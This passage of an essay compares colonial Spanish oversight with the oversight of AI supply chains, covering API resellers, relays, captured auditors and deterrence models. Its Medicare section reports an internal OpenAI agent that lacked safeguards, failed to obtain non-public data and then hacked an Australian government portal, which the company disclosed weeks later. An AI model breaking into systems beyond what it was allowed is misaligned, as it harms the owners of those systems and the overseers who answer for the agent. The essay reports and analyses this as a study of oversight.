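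| Cloud host | Often only the host can see them | The host knows its customer; the developer may not | Very little |
| Unofficial reseller | They arrive under the reseller's account | Hidden behind the reseller | Nothing reliable |
| Customer's own servers | Only what the contract makes the customer report | The company that signed the licence | Only what the customer reports |
| Open-weight model | No | No, beyond rough download figures | No |

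Even with the best of these views, the developer usually cannot see what happens after an answer leaves its servers. Suppose the employer from the hiring example sends 300 CVs through the API and gets back a ranked list. The developer could read every CV and score, but it could not tell whether the recruiter interviewed some of the low-ranked applicants or rejected everyone below tenth place without looking at their applications. The usage policy might allow the first and forbid the second, but the developer's records would be identical in both cases.

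Developers can see somewhat more when AI models work as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. When an agent sends an email or searches a database, the tool's reply has to go back to the model, so a developer that runs the model can see some of the consequences as well as the advice. The developer still has to notice the one harmful action among many ordinary ones.

Companies closer to the user also keep records, but few appear to record information about the other people their systems affect. *Accountability Capture* (2025) surveyed organisations on the records they keep of their algorithmic systems. In 41 per cent of responses the organisation recorded information about users, and in 29 per cent about employees of other organisations. Only 9 per cent mentioned recording information about others affected by the outcomes. This last group would include a rejected job applicant,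 to whom a villager in an encomienda is a loose parallel.

Customers have good reasons to limit what a developer can see. *Accountability Capture* warns that detailed records of other firms' activity can help with corporate espionage, and gives the example of Amazon, which used sales data from its retail platform to find profitable markets and launch competing products. A software company might fear the same from a developer that also sells its own applications. The Crown's officials had many objections to inspections, but could not have had this commercial one. Even customers who obey a developer's safety rules may therefore resist when it asks to see more to enforce them.

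### The accountability horizon

Researchers use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, because it signs contracts and exchanges payments with them. It seldom knows much about the firms beyond them. In the hiring example, the developer knows the cloud host, the host knows the software company, and the software company knows the employer, but the employer may not know whose model is ranking the applicants.

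Some companies can see more of a supply chain than others. A large cloud provider, for example, may supply several companies in the same chain and so see more of it than a small software firm can. Chains also change. An application that detects a face in a video might send the image to one company's recognition service today and to a different one next month, so a list of suppliers made today would then be out of date.

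*Position is Power* (2025) describes this problem in system prompts, the standing instructions that a company adds ahead of the user's words. Several companies in a chain can each add instructions, and each can see only its own. If the finished product starts to treat one group of people worse than another, no company can tell whether the cause was its own instructions, another company's, or a conflict between them. A developer that runs the model is a partial exception because the combined text reaches its servers, but that text may not show which company wrote which line.

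Companies in the supply chain already have some of the missing information, but according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), they tend to keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality. A contract or a law could require them to share it. In other cases, a company may not know that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several companies' technologies are combined and put to use. The problem would then go undiscovered even if every company reported honestly, so better reporting duties would need to be combined with a test of the whole system.

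The Spanish Crown had better channels for complaints than a developer has. Bishops could write to the Crown without going through the viceroy, and a residencia judge took accusations from the public. A recruiter who notices that the ranking software rejects every applicant over fifty would normally tell her employer or the software company. She has little reason to write to the developer and may not know who it is.

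### A map drawn from public documents

Outside researchers have tried to map the AI supply chain, which its own members cannot see. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 major model providers and searched Google month by month for news of their partnerships, investments, acquisitions and licences. They collected over 13,000 documents covering November 2022 to October 2026. They then ran a language model over each document twice to extract every relationship between two organisations, such as one supplying or investing in the other.

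This produced a network of about 9,700 organisations and other actors. After merging duplicates and dropping those that appeared fewer than three times, Cen and colleagues had 4,520 actors and 37,472 links. They checked 50 randomly chosen relationships by hand against the original pages. Forty-five were right in every detail they checked, four had sources they could no longer check, and one described a deal as proposed when it was already in place.

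The map shows how quickly a developer's technology moves beyond its direct customers. In one entry, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses OpenAI's models under a licence from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The map also shows how much passes through a few large companies, with the most connected tenth of firms accounting for about 80 per cent of established links between companies. A regulator who wanted to see more could start with those firms' records, which would be easier than questioning thousands of deployers.

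Cen and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their map. They searched in English, from San Francisco, and their choice of starting companies gave them the best coverage of the area around large developers. Employers and hospitals at the far end of the chain are the hardest to see, both on the map and for the developers themselves. About 80 per cent of the entries for a given month each rest on a single document. Many of those documents are press releases, in which companies may exaggerate a deal or leave out its problems. The Council of the Indies had a similar difficulty, since its files also consisted largely of what interested parties had chosen to send.

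### Unofficial resale

Some links will never be publicly announced. A customer who signs up for a developer's API receives a key, a secret code that identifies the account to charge. If he resells access, the developer's records show one busy customer, though hundreds of unknown people may be sending requests through his account. The developer might notice an odd pattern of use and close the account, but the reseller can open another.

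Developers' terms forbid customers from reselling or sharing their keys. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) explains why a market exists anyway. Developers block access from certain regions for legal and security reasons, and they set prices with companies in mind. Researchers in China and students without a budget still want to use the leading models, and unofficial sellers offer them discounted access from any location. Many buyers therefore have ordinary purposes, and the traffic they add makes malicious buyers harder to detect.

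The buyer cannot see very far either. The subtitle of *Real Money, Fake Models* indicates that some sellers deceive customers about which model they are providing. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) examines the answers, tool permissions and billing of relays, which are services that pass requests between a user and a model. A relay could alter a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user, so safety instructions written by a developer or a customer might arrive altered.

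On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* about a rise since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. The attackers used software, originally designed for testing a client's defences, that directs AI agents to search for weaknesses and exploit them. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that attackers combined this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Of the routes in the table, these are the two where a developer knows least about who is using its model.

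The NCSC did not say how many attacks used resold access, so we can't tell from its warning how large that part of the problem is. It also said that the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses and that the software was noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now. An organisation under attack may therefore detect activity that the developer cannot see. The developer will learn of it only if the victim can work out which model the attacker used and has some way to report it to the developer.

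### The Medicare breach

In the table, a developer using its own model on its own computers can see the most. OpenAI was in that position in June 2026, yet it took weeks to record that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament after a senator asked for them.

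OpenAI staff had asked an internal agent, which lacked a public model's usual safeguards, to research medical spending. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, also reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

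OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during their daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and two national cyber security bodies heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Officials were furious that the company had taken months to tell them, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026).

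| Stage | Time | What held the information up |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | Staff had to find one run among billions |
| Internal record to email | At least 29 days | Unexplained: checking, legal caution or reluctance are all possible |
| Email to first reader | Almost 36 hours | The message sat in a public inbox |
| Email to prime minister's office and national cyber bodies | Nine days | Agency staff first had to confirm the vulnerability, and then the news had to move up through government |

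The month between the internal record and the email is the hardest part to judge. OpenAI may have spent it confirming what the agent had done, since a false alarm would have been embarrassing and the agency would have had to investigate it. Someone may also have wanted to put off an awkward conversation. The dates fit both explanations. A reporting deadline would have made the question easier to settle, because OpenAI would have had to report on time or explain the delay.

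The case is unusual because the developer was running the agent itself, and one incident cannot show how long reports normally take. But a breach by a customer's agent would probably have been harder to find, because in this case OpenAI owned the records and did not need permission to read them.

### Delay, concealment and overload

Asking whether faster messages would have helped is one way to separate the reasons a distant authority sees poorly. With a telegraph, Chile's soldiers could not have used the excuse that the order of 1612 had not reached them. But the townspeople could still have renamed their captives "free servants", and that name would only have reached Spain sooner.

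Networks have mostly removed the delay that comes from distance. A developer can change its usage policy in an afternoon and block an API key in seconds, whereas the Council could wait two years to learn whether its last letter had arrived. This advantage is limited because an agent can also do damage before anyone starts reading the log. The developer loses the advantage entirely with an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded.

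Faster communications do not prevent concealment, because people can send false reports over them as easily as true ones. A reseller hides its buyers because its income depends on them, much as an encomendero had reason to hide the tribute he took above the legal amount.

Technology has helped more with overload than with concealment. López de Velasco could not search 200 volumes for a phrase, but OpenAI's staff eventually found one bad run among billions, and developers can use AI models to read logs that no human team could finish. Somebody still has to decide what to look for and act on what turns up. Letting more people write in, the Crown's remedy for concealment, adds to this work. Services Australia had an inbox where anyone could send a security warning, and OpenAI's email went unread there for a day and a half.

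## Why do local enforcers side with the people they police?

A centre that cannot watch a distant place has to find somebody there to do it. In the bakery example, the owner paid a neighbour to keep watch, but the neighbour stopped reporting problems because the manager gave him free rolls. King Ferdinand's inspectors on Hispaniola had a reason to side with the colonists even without bribes, because under the Laws of Burgos they held Indigenous workers themselves, as the colonists did.

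### The inspectors of Burgos

The island's governor, Diego Columbus, and its judges and officials chose each settlement's two inspectors from its oldest residents. The laws granted these inspectors Indigenous workers in encomienda, partly in return for inspecting. An inspector who insisted that his neighbours give their workers the full meat ration would have had to give it to his own workers too.

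Each settlement's inspectors had to tour every place with Indigenous workers twice a year, taking turns so that each could see what the other had done. They kept a register of the workers' names, births and deaths, and watched the encomendero hand over the yearly clothing. An encomendero who wanted a worker punished had to bring him to an inspector, so the official who protected the workers also disciplined them for their employers.

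The laws included some safeguards against this danger. An inspector who neglected the rules, especially those on food and hammocks, would lose his own workers. If he found a runaway and kept him, he would lose one of his workers to whoever accused him. Every two years, Columbus and his officials had to hold a residencia, a formal review of the inspectors' conduct, and report the number of births and deaths to the king.

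But the men who had to impose these penalties shared the inspectors' interests. The laws end by threatening to take away the Indigenous workers that the governor, judges and officials themselves held. *Leyes de Burgos* (Pizarro Zelaya, 2013) reports that some of the highest officials, such as Vázquez de Ayllón, also took part in the profitable trade in people captured on other islands. We can't tell from the laws how many inspectors ignored violations, but an honest inspector would have had little support from his superiors.

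### How an enforcer changes sides

A local enforcer can side with the people he polices without being bribed. He may go into business with them, marry into their families, or need their goodwill to live comfortably. The way he gets his post and his pay can also tie him to them.

In eighteenth-century Peru, audiencia judges often went into business with the corregidores, the governors they supervised, although the law explicitly forbade it. One such business was the repartimiento, in which a corregidor forced Indigenous villagers to buy goods at inflated prices. Merchants supplied the goods and the credit, and some judges were close to the merchants. If the villagers complained, the case could come before a judge who had a share in the profits.

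Low pay had a similar effect in Mexico City. *Empire of Justice* (Rosenmüller 2019) describes an usher at the audiencia who charged Indigenous people higher fees than the rules allowed. The usher argued that natural law permitted this because he had a lot of work and no salary. Judges there justified taking gifts by saying that the city was expensive. Both arguments may have been sincere, but the fees and gifts meant that the court's staff lived partly off the people who needed its help.

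The Crown saw even buying a house as a warning sign that a judge was settling into local society. In 1719 Francisco Garzarón, who was conducting a royal inspection (visita) of the high court (audiencia) in Mexico City, suspended a judge on charges that included buying a house. The judge produced a royal decree of 1663 that allowed the purchase. The prosecutor of the Council of the Indies replied that the later compilation of colonial law had cancelled the decree, and in 1724 the king and the Council convicted the judge.

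### Why the Crown sold its judgeships

For decades, the Spanish Crown sold the posts of the people who were supposed to enforce its laws. It had long sold minor offices, such as notaries' posts and seats on town councils. Guardado explains in *Introduction* (2025), the opening chapter of her book *The Venal Origins of Development in Spanish America*, that Charles II decided in 1670 to sell posts with real power over the population because he needed money for his wars. Spain was at war for fifty-one of the next eighty years, and when Charles died in 1700 the royal household could not afford his funeral.

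The Crown sold provincial governorships first and began selling audiencia seats in 1687. By the time it stopped in 1751, it had sold more than 2,600 posts. It also sold exemptions from the rules meant to keep judges impartial. A judge could pay for permission to own property in his district, to have relatives in other government posts, or to skip the transfer that normally came every five years. Some families bought seats for underage sons.

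Most of the men who bought seats on the audiencias were creoles, people of Spanish descent born in the colonies. The Crown distrusted them and rarely appointed them on merit, so buying was their main way in. The table shows how new judges got their seats between 1687 and 1751, using figures from *Corruption and the Value of Public Office* (Guardado, 2018).

| Birthplace | Bought the seat | Received it by appointment | Total |
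|---|---|---|---|
| The colonies | 109 | 29 | 138 |
| Spain | 13 | 162 | 175 |
| Total | 122 | 191 | 313 |

Selling an office does not have to produce bad officials. Montesquieu preferred it to handing posts to royal favourites, and Jeremy Bentham thought that a buyer would look after his office if it paid him a salary instead of fees. In nineteenth-century China, officials who bought their posts differed little from those who passed the examinations. Guardado argues that Spanish America was different because the posts offered large gains on the side and the buyers had weaker ties to the Crown than appointed officials did, so they had less to lose by displeasing it.

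The Crown also found it hard to dismiss officials who had bought their posts, because it would have had to refund them. It removed several audiencia judges for self-dealing, then reinstated them because it did not have the money for the refunds.

Merchants wanted governorships because a governor could force a whole province to buy their goods. In *El asalto de los mercaderes al gobierno político del virreinato del Perú*, Andújar Castillo (2024) found that merchants took over many of Peru's main governorships between 1704 and 1720. Some governed in person and others through a third party. Viceroys charged a fee to let buyers resell their posts privately, so some provinces had governors whom the king had never appointed.

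### What the price of a governorship measures

Corrupt officials don't disclose what they take, so historians have had only scattered evidence of it. Guardado addressed this problem by looking at what people paid to get the job.

Suppose a man in Madrid is thinking of buying a governorship in Peru. The salary is the same whichever judges sit on the audiencia. He offers 3,000 pesos if he expects the judges to punish forced sales and 5,000 if he expects them to leave him alone, so lax supervision is worth 2,000 pesos to him. Actual buyers paid about 4,000 pesos on average, or four years' salary for a five-year post, so they must have expected to make money in other ways.

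A governor had good reason to care who the audiencia's judges were. One of them helped the viceroy choose who would conduct his residencia, the inquiry held at the end of his term, and the audiencia then had to confirm the verdict. It could overturn a conviction or fail to ratify it, which ended the inquiry without a ruling. The audiencia could also investigate a governor during his term, and it heard appeals from people he had harmed.

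Prices are an imperfect measure, because the governorship of a province with a pleasant climate or a rich mine would cost more whoever the judges were. Guardado therefore compared the price of the same governorship at different dates, which removed the effect of anything about the province that stayed the same.

### Using judges' deaths as a natural experiment

However, the make-up of the audiencia did not change at random. The Crown might have sent its most trusted judges to the most valuable districts, or career judges might have avoided places where many people were bidding for governorships. In either case, the price of governorships would vary with the make-up of the audiencia even if supervision made no difference.

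Guardado avoided this problem by using judges' deaths, which changed the court on dates that neither the Crown nor the bidders had chosen. Judges normally served for life or until promotion, and of the 155 whose departure she classified in the 2018 paper, 81 died in office. She checked that the deaths did not coincide with changes in silver production or with the Crown's decisions to sell governorships. Age was the only personal characteristic that clearly predicted death.

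The paper covers the whole empire. Guardado measured the share of each audiencia's judges who were born in Spain, most of whom were career judges. She first estimated that each death of a Spanish-born judge between two sales of a governorship lowered the Spanish-born share by about 3.8 percentage points on average, because a creole sometimes took the seat. She then compared the change in share predicted from these deaths with the change in the governorship's price. When the Spanish-born share rose by ten percentage points, the price fell by about 18 per cent.

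A simpler comparison, which ignores the deaths, shows almost no effect. Guardado suggests that Madrid's records of who sat on each court may have been out of date, making the simple comparison less accurate, and that the courts with the most deaths may have reacted more strongly than the rest. Both explanations are reasonable, but the result depends on the deaths method being sound.

Birthplace is also only a rough proxy for whether a judge bought his seat. A ten-point rise in the Spanish-born share came with only a three-point fall in the share of judges who had bought their seats, so the paper measures something broader than the effect of sales. Spanish-born judges were less likely to own property in their districts but more likely to have a local wife. This suggests that owning land or a business mattered more than marriage, at least to the people bidding for governorships.

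The Crown removed 17 of the 73 creole judges in the sample for disciplinary reasons, against 9 of the 82 born in Spain. This difference doesn't prove that creoles were more corrupt by nature, because the Crown already distrusted them and its inspectors may have scrutinized them more closely.

### Prices and uprisings in Peru

Guardado's later study of Peru directly examines judges who had bought their seats. *Venality in a Hierarchical Bureaucracy*, which accompanied her 2022 article, summarises the study. She again used deaths as a source of chance variation and found that the price of governorships rose faster when these judges dominated the audiencia. The effect was larger in provinces where governors were known to make money on the side from taxes, forced sales, mining or trade.

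Uprisings were also much more likely in periods when buyers dominated the court. An uprising is a sign that people in the province had had enough, while a high price shows only what a governor hoped to take. The link is less direct than the one with prices, since a revolt can also follow a bad harvest or a quarrel over a local leader. Guardado's 2025 book finds that selling offices made such crises worse, with drought and El Niño weather more likely to end in violence where the practice had been more intense.

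*Captured Administration* (Guardado 2025) also extends the analysis of collusion beyond Peru. The value of governorships rises steeply with the share of audiencia judges who had bought their seats. Much of the effect comes from judges with strong local connections and from regions that foreign powers were less likely to attack. The Crown cared less about the quality of its judges in those regions, which may be why those judges were easier to win over.

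Guardado (2018), in *Office-Selling, Corruption, and Long-Term Development in Peru*, found that governorships of the provinces with the most to extract sold for higher prices and attracted worse buyers. Villagers in those provinces, who most needed an honest governor, were therefore less likely to get one.

Buyers also took checks other than the audiencia into account. *Checks and Balances in the Colonial Government of Peru* (Guardado 2023) compared several royal and church bodies and found that the audiencia and the density of parishes had the greatest effect on prices. A parish priest could have his own reasons to quarrel with a governor, and he did not owe his post to the same sale. The overlapping authorities that caused so much trouble for the Council seem to have restrained governors at least some of the time.

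Ending the sale of offices did not break up the networks. Many buyers stayed in office for years after 1751, and new governors had heard how much their predecessors had made. In the 1740s two Spanish officials reported on abuses across Peru and what is now Ecuador after years of undercover work, and the bishop of Arequipa was still writing to the king about the same abuses in the 1770s. By then the Crown had legalised the forced sales of goods, which made money for officials and merchants.

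### Capture, incompetence or local knowledge?

Colonial officials gave a more flattering explanation for holding back orders. They said they knew the country better than the government in Madrid did, and some of them were surely right. Rosenmüller describes judges and officials in New Spain who held back orders that clashed with local experience or with other laws.

Local capture explains the evidence from Peru better than local knowledge does. There, a court full of judges who had bought their seats raised the price of governorships most where governors had the most to gain, and the population rebelled more often. If judges were lenient mainly because they knew local conditions, they should have been lenient wherever the rules fitted badly, and people in those provinces should have been no worse off.

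Incompetence is harder to rule out. Some of the men who bought seats had no proper law degree, and a governor has as little to fear from a court that never reaches his case as from one that sides with him. Guardado thinks collusion and inefficiency probably both played a part. The importance of judges with local connections points towards collusion, though a landowner's son who had bought his seat could have been both well connected and bad at his job.

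The local ties that help an enforcer understand a place can also lead him to side with the people he polices. A judge who had grown up in Lima and owned an estate nearby probably understood the province better than a newcomer from Salamanca. He knew which of a governor's excuses were false, but his friends and his income gave him reasons to accept them anyway.

### Local staff at an AI company

AI companies do not auction their compliance jobs, so there are no sale prices from which to estimate expected misconduct. Any parallel with Spain's colonies has to rest on the ties between local staff and their customers.

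Suppose a developer forbids customers to use its model to track political opponents, but its subsidiary in another country earns half its revenue from the interior ministry there. The subsidiary's account manager used to work at the ministry and may want to return, and his bonus rises with the ministry's spending. When headquarters hears a rumour about surveillance and asks him what the ministry does with the model, he replies that it uses the model for "document analysis", which doesn't rule out surveillance.

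That may be true only in name, just as the captives in La Concepción were "servants" only in name. If the ministry runs the model on its own machines, headquarters may have only the manager's word. It can dismiss him for leaving something out, but it has to find out first, and he is the person best placed to tell it.

He may also keep quiet because a secrecy law forbids him to describe the ministry's work to foreigners, or because he believes the ministry is protecting his country. Neither reason is capture in the sense of shared profit, so cutting his bonus would not change his answer. The developer would need to know his reason before it could deal with the problem.

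An independent reseller probably has less reason to enforce the rules than a subsidiary does. It may earn a commission on everything the customer uses and have no other income from the developer. Reporting a customer would cost it that commission, and the customer might move to a reseller that asked fewer questions. The inspectors under the Laws of Burgos at least stood to lose their workers if they were negligent. A reseller faces a comparable penalty only if the developer is willing to lose the reseller's sales.

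Local staff will also sometimes be right that a rule is bad. Suppose a developer requires a doctor to approve every message that a hospital's chatbot sends to patients. Staff might point out that no doctor is free at three in the morning and that patients are waiting hours for simple answers. Headquarters can ask who gains from an exception, and whether the staff requested it openly or somebody found it later in the logs. An open request may still be self-interested, but it gives headquarters a chance to refuse.

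### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

Hiring an outside auditor may not avoid these problems. He has no stake in the customer's project, but he may have a stake in being hired again. Suppose a company pays an auditor 80,000 euros a year to check whether its AI system follows the developer's rules, and would normally keep him for five years. If he reports a serious fault in the first year and the company replaces him, he loses 320,000 euros in later fees, whereas missing the fault harms him only if somebody else finds it.

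Before an audit begins, a company can talk to several firms and hire the one that proposes the narrowest inspection. The auditor might then do honest work on everything he examines and still never see the part of the system that breaks the rules. A governor in Peru was in a similar position when his business partner on the audiencia helped choose the judge for his residencia.

Reputation gives auditors a reason to be strict. An audit is worth paying for only if regulators and customers believe it, so an auditor known for approving everything would eventually find few buyers. This incentive is weaker when outsiders are unlikely to discover that an audit was wrong. A rejected job applicant, for example, may never learn that an AI model ranked her CV.

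Guardado's method is one way to look for capture without waiting for a scandal. A developer could compare the number of violations reported before and after auditors or compliance managers leave for reasons unrelated to their work, such as retirement, illness or a family move. If reports regularly jumped when replacements arrived, their predecessors might have been overlooking violations. Newcomers might also report more because they are keen or don't yet know which alarms are false, so the developer would still have to check whether the new reports were true.

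## When does breaking the rules pay?

An honest auditor changes little if the company he reports earned more by breaking the rule than it pays in fines. The bakery manager sold old bread because he gained more from it than he lost through the owner's penalties. A governor in Peru, an encomendero and a company selling AI systems can make the same comparison, though with much less certainty about the gains and penalties.

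### The deterrence condition

A rule deters someone who cares only about money when the chance of being caught and punished, times the penalty, exceeds the gain from breaking it. For an offender to be punished, somebody has to notice the offence, report it and prove it, and then the authorities have to collect the penalty. If each of these four steps succeeds half the time, the chance of punishment is one in sixteen, so the penalty has to be more than sixteen times the gain.

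Taking back the profit is therefore not enough to deter offenders. If a court confiscates exactly what an offender gained, he is no worse off than if he had obeyed, and he keeps the profit whenever he isn't caught.

Delay weakens a penalty further. Someone who can earn 10 per cent a year on his money needs to set aside only 62 pesos today to pay a fine of 100 pesos in five years. A fine delayed that long would have to be 61 per cent larger to have the same effect as an immediate one.

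A penalty deters more if a conviction also means losing future contracts or posts. If those are worth V to the offender today, the condition becomes p × (F / (1 + r)^t + V) > G, where r is the yearly interest rate and t is the number of years before he pays. A small fine can therefore deter a firm with twenty years of orders to lose, while a much larger one may not deter an official who is about to go home.

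### What a governor could make

In late seventeenth-century Peru, provincial governorships sold for between 1,500 and 6,000 pesos. Estimates of a governor's profit over five years ranged up to 50,000 pesos. His salary explains little of that. Cook's *The Corregidores of the Colca Valley, Peru* puts one governor's salary in 1590 at 1,200 pesos a year.

Much of the rest could come from tribute. Villagers owed the Crown cloth, llamas and silver, and the official value of the goods was often far below the market price. Juan de Ulloa Mogollón became governor of the Colca Valley, in southern Peru, in 1583, and several people later accused him of illegally making 30,000 pesos in five or six years. Tribute llamas were officially valued at 2.5 pesos each, but he suggested that village leaders collect them and sell them at market, where they usually fetched 5.5 pesos and sometimes 7. He also sold maize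 from community land to a friend, who resold it in a gold-mining district.

Cloth could be even more profitable. In the early seventeenth century, some governors took it as tribute at 2 pesos a piece and sold it for 7 or 8. One district of the valley, Yanque Collaguas, had owed 3,220 pieces a year under the 1570s assessment. A governor who diverted 1,000 pieces a year at the later prices would have made 5,000 to 6,000 pesos before transport costs, at least four times his salary.

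The figure of 50,000 pesos is the top of a range, and a governor's enemies had reason to exaggerate. A governor also had expenses beyond the price of the post. Diego de Treves y Brito, whom the king appointed in 1586, complained that he had spent more than 20,000 ducats bringing his household to Peru and that the viceroy had then cut his salary. Such expenses may help explain why bidders did not push the price of a governorship closer to 50,000 pesos. They could also leave a governor deep in debt when he arrived, which gave him more reason to take risks.

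### The penalty the Crown needed

The table applies the deterrence condition to three levels of illegal profit: the top estimate, the sum in the accusation against Ulloa Mogollón, and a smaller sum of 10,000 pesos. Each entry is the penalty, in pesos, at which a governor would break even on average. The penalty includes any profit he had to hand back, and the calculation ignores delay.

| Chance of conviction | Profit of 10,000 | Profit of 30,000 | Profit of 50,000 |
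|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| 25% | 40,000 | 120,000 | 200,000 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 |
| 5% | 200,000 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 |

At a 10 per cent chance of conviction, deterring a governor from making an illegal profit of 30,000 pesos would have taken a penalty of 300,000 pesos, or 250 years of his salary. Hardly any governor could have paid that. Suppose a governor had 10,000 pesos of his own and made 50,000 illegally. The Crown could take at most 60,000 pesos from him, so fines alone would deter him only if it convicted more than five in six such governors. Prison, exile and a ban from office could make up some of the difference, and a residencia could end in any of them.

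The chance of conviction was probably far below five in six. A governor's successor generally conducted his residencia, and the audiencia in Lima reported in 1616 that villagers toned down their complaints to stay on good terms with the incoming governor. The successor might also be planning to trade in cloth himself. The prospect of future business did little to restrain governors in the Colca Valley, because the first ten stayed only three and a half years on average.

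Even so, some governors seem to have passed up the money. Witnesses said that Lucas de Cadabal, who governed the valley from 1581, left it a poor man with nothing but his salary. The judge who heard them was his successor, Ulloa Mogollón. Cook thinks that the residencia prevented some abuses and many governors were honest, but that most tried to get as rich as they could in a short time. The deterrence condition describes the temptation they faced, which a governor's conscience or loyalty to the king could still outweigh.

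### Forced sales

Governors also profited from the repartimiento, the forced sale of goods to villagers. Suppose a merchant supplies a governor with 300 mules on credit at 20 pesos each, and the governor makes families buy them for 45 pesos each. He collects 13,500 pesos, repays the merchant 6,000 and keeps 7,500, which is more than the most expensive of those governorships cost.

In an ordinary market the families would refuse. But the governor was also the local judge, so a villager who refused to pay for his mule had to argue his case before the man who had sold it. An appeal to the audiencia meant a long journey to a court that might be no more impartial.

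Forced sales were also harder for the treasury to notice than the resale of tribute. A governor who diverted the king's cloth left the treasury with less to sell, but if he overcharged villagers for mules, the tribute could still arrive in full, at least until they ran out of money. Once the Crown legalised the sales, a governor who kept within the permitted terms risked no penalty for them.

### How scarce labour made obedience costlier

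Disease and ill-treatment killed so many Indigenous people that colonists began to run short of workers, and obeying protective rules then meant losing more output. Suppose an encomendero has 200 workers and needs 50 for his mine. A rule on rest keeps a quarter of them away at any time, which leaves him 150, so he loses no gold by obeying it. After an epidemic, he has only 60 workers. The same rule now leaves him 45, and he loses output every day he follows it.

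Tribute worked similarly where a village owed a fixed total. If 400 taxpayers owed 2,000 pesos between them, each paid 5. If half died and nobody revised the total, each survivor owed 10. A fair reassessment would have returned the rate to 5 pesos and halved the encomendero's income.

The scarcity of labour also set employers against one another, which occasionally helped to enforce a rule. Diego Peralta Cabeza de Vaca, who became governor of the Colca Valley in 1596, owned silver mines near La Paz and illegally tried to send the valley's labourers to work in them. The town council of Arequipa stopped him almost at once, because it wanted the same labourers for itself. The next year, the council complained that villagers, who had been paying some of their tribute in silver instead of goods, now grew only enough to earn the money. It persuaded the viceroy to order them to pay in goods again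 unless the governor could justify an exception.

In principle, scarcity should also have made encomenderos take better care of their remaining workers, who were hard to replace. How much this mattered to an encomendero depended on how long he expected to keep his grant.

### Heirs and short horizons

Suppose an encomendero can use his workers for either light farm work or mining. Farm work brings him 1,000 pesos a year, and the community survives. Mining brings 2,000 pesos in the first year, but a fifth of the workers die or flee each year, and his income falls with their numbers. The table includes only his income, on the assumption that he is indifferent to the deaths.

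| Years he keeps the grant | Total from farm work | Total from mining |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,000 | 6,723 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 8,926 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 9,885 |

With these numbers, mining pays better for anyone who expects to lose the grant within eight years. The first grants in a new colony usually lasted three to five years. An encomendero could not sell or mortgage his grant, and in practice nobody held him responsible for the state of the community when the grant ended. His main financial reason to leave the community in good condition was therefore that an heir might inherit the grant.

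The New Laws' ban on inheritance took that reason away. Charles repealed the ban too soon for anyone to measure its effect on how encomenderos treated people, but it gave an ageing encomendero a reason to take as much as he could before he died, the opposite of what the laws were meant to do. Even a long horizon didn't guarantee decent treatment. Slaveholders owned people for life, and one who could buy replacements cheaply might still profit from working them to death.

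Some economists have argued that short grants suited the Crown. In their account, wealth in the colonies attracted foreign attack and was expensive to defend, while silver was cheaper to guard once it reached Spain. Short grants pushed encomenderos to turn labour into exports quickly, much as a tax on wealth left in the colonies would have. Once the population had fallen, the Crown could lengthen the grants and forbid the deadliest kinds of work. The economists point out that the same sequence occurred in one colony after another, and that the Crown refused to make grants permanent even when colonists offered to pay.

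The Crown may have refused permanent grants for a different reason. Many historians think it feared creating a powerful colonial nobility, and Cook judges that a permanent class of encomenderos would inevitably have broken with Spain. The sequence also has a simpler explanation. The Crown had few officials in a new colony and could restrict encomenderos only after sending more. The economists are more convincing about what short grants encouraged encomenderos to do than about what the Crown intended.

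### The proxy compliance model

A company that sells AI systems has to decide how much to spend on preventing harm, and its customers and the authorities can see only part of what it does. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this decision with a vendor, a deployer that buys from it, and a regulator that needs evidence before it can punish anyone. Burnat and Davidson call the outcome "proxy compliance" when the vendor meets the visible requirements but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

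The vendor first chooses how far to let others check the system (its auditability) and how much to do to reduce harm (its mitigation). The deployer buys only if auditability reaches a fixed minimum, and then decides how closely to monitor the system. If the system causes harm, the chance that anyone has usable evidence rises with both auditability and monitoring.

Now suppose the deployer has built its software and working methods around the product, so switching vendors would be expensive. The deployer can no longer credibly threaten to leave, which makes evidence of harm less useful to it, so it monitors less. Less monitoring produces less evidence, which lowers the vendor's expected penalty. The vendor then cuts its mitigation, and the system does more harm.

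The vendor keeps auditability exactly at the minimum, because anything more would cost money and help the regulator build a case. It produces no extra paperwork to cover up the harm, so a buyer who compared its documents over time would see no change as the harm increased.

In the model, the chance of harm is θ − e, where θ is the initial risk and e is mitigation. The chance of evidence is p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm), where t is auditability, m is monitoring, and α and β are their weights. Without independent audits, the vendor's expected penalty is λF × (θ − e) × p, where λF is the size of the penalty. This is the p × F of the deterrence condition multiplied by the chance of harm. When there is evidence, the deployer can recover a share δ / (1 + s) of its loss, where s is the switching cost and δ is the share it could recover if switching were free.

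In Burnat and Davidson's example, the initial risk is 60 per cent, and society would do best to eliminate it.

| | High switching cost (s = 9) | Low switching cost (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of loss the deployer can recover with evidence | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of evidence | 21% | 26% |
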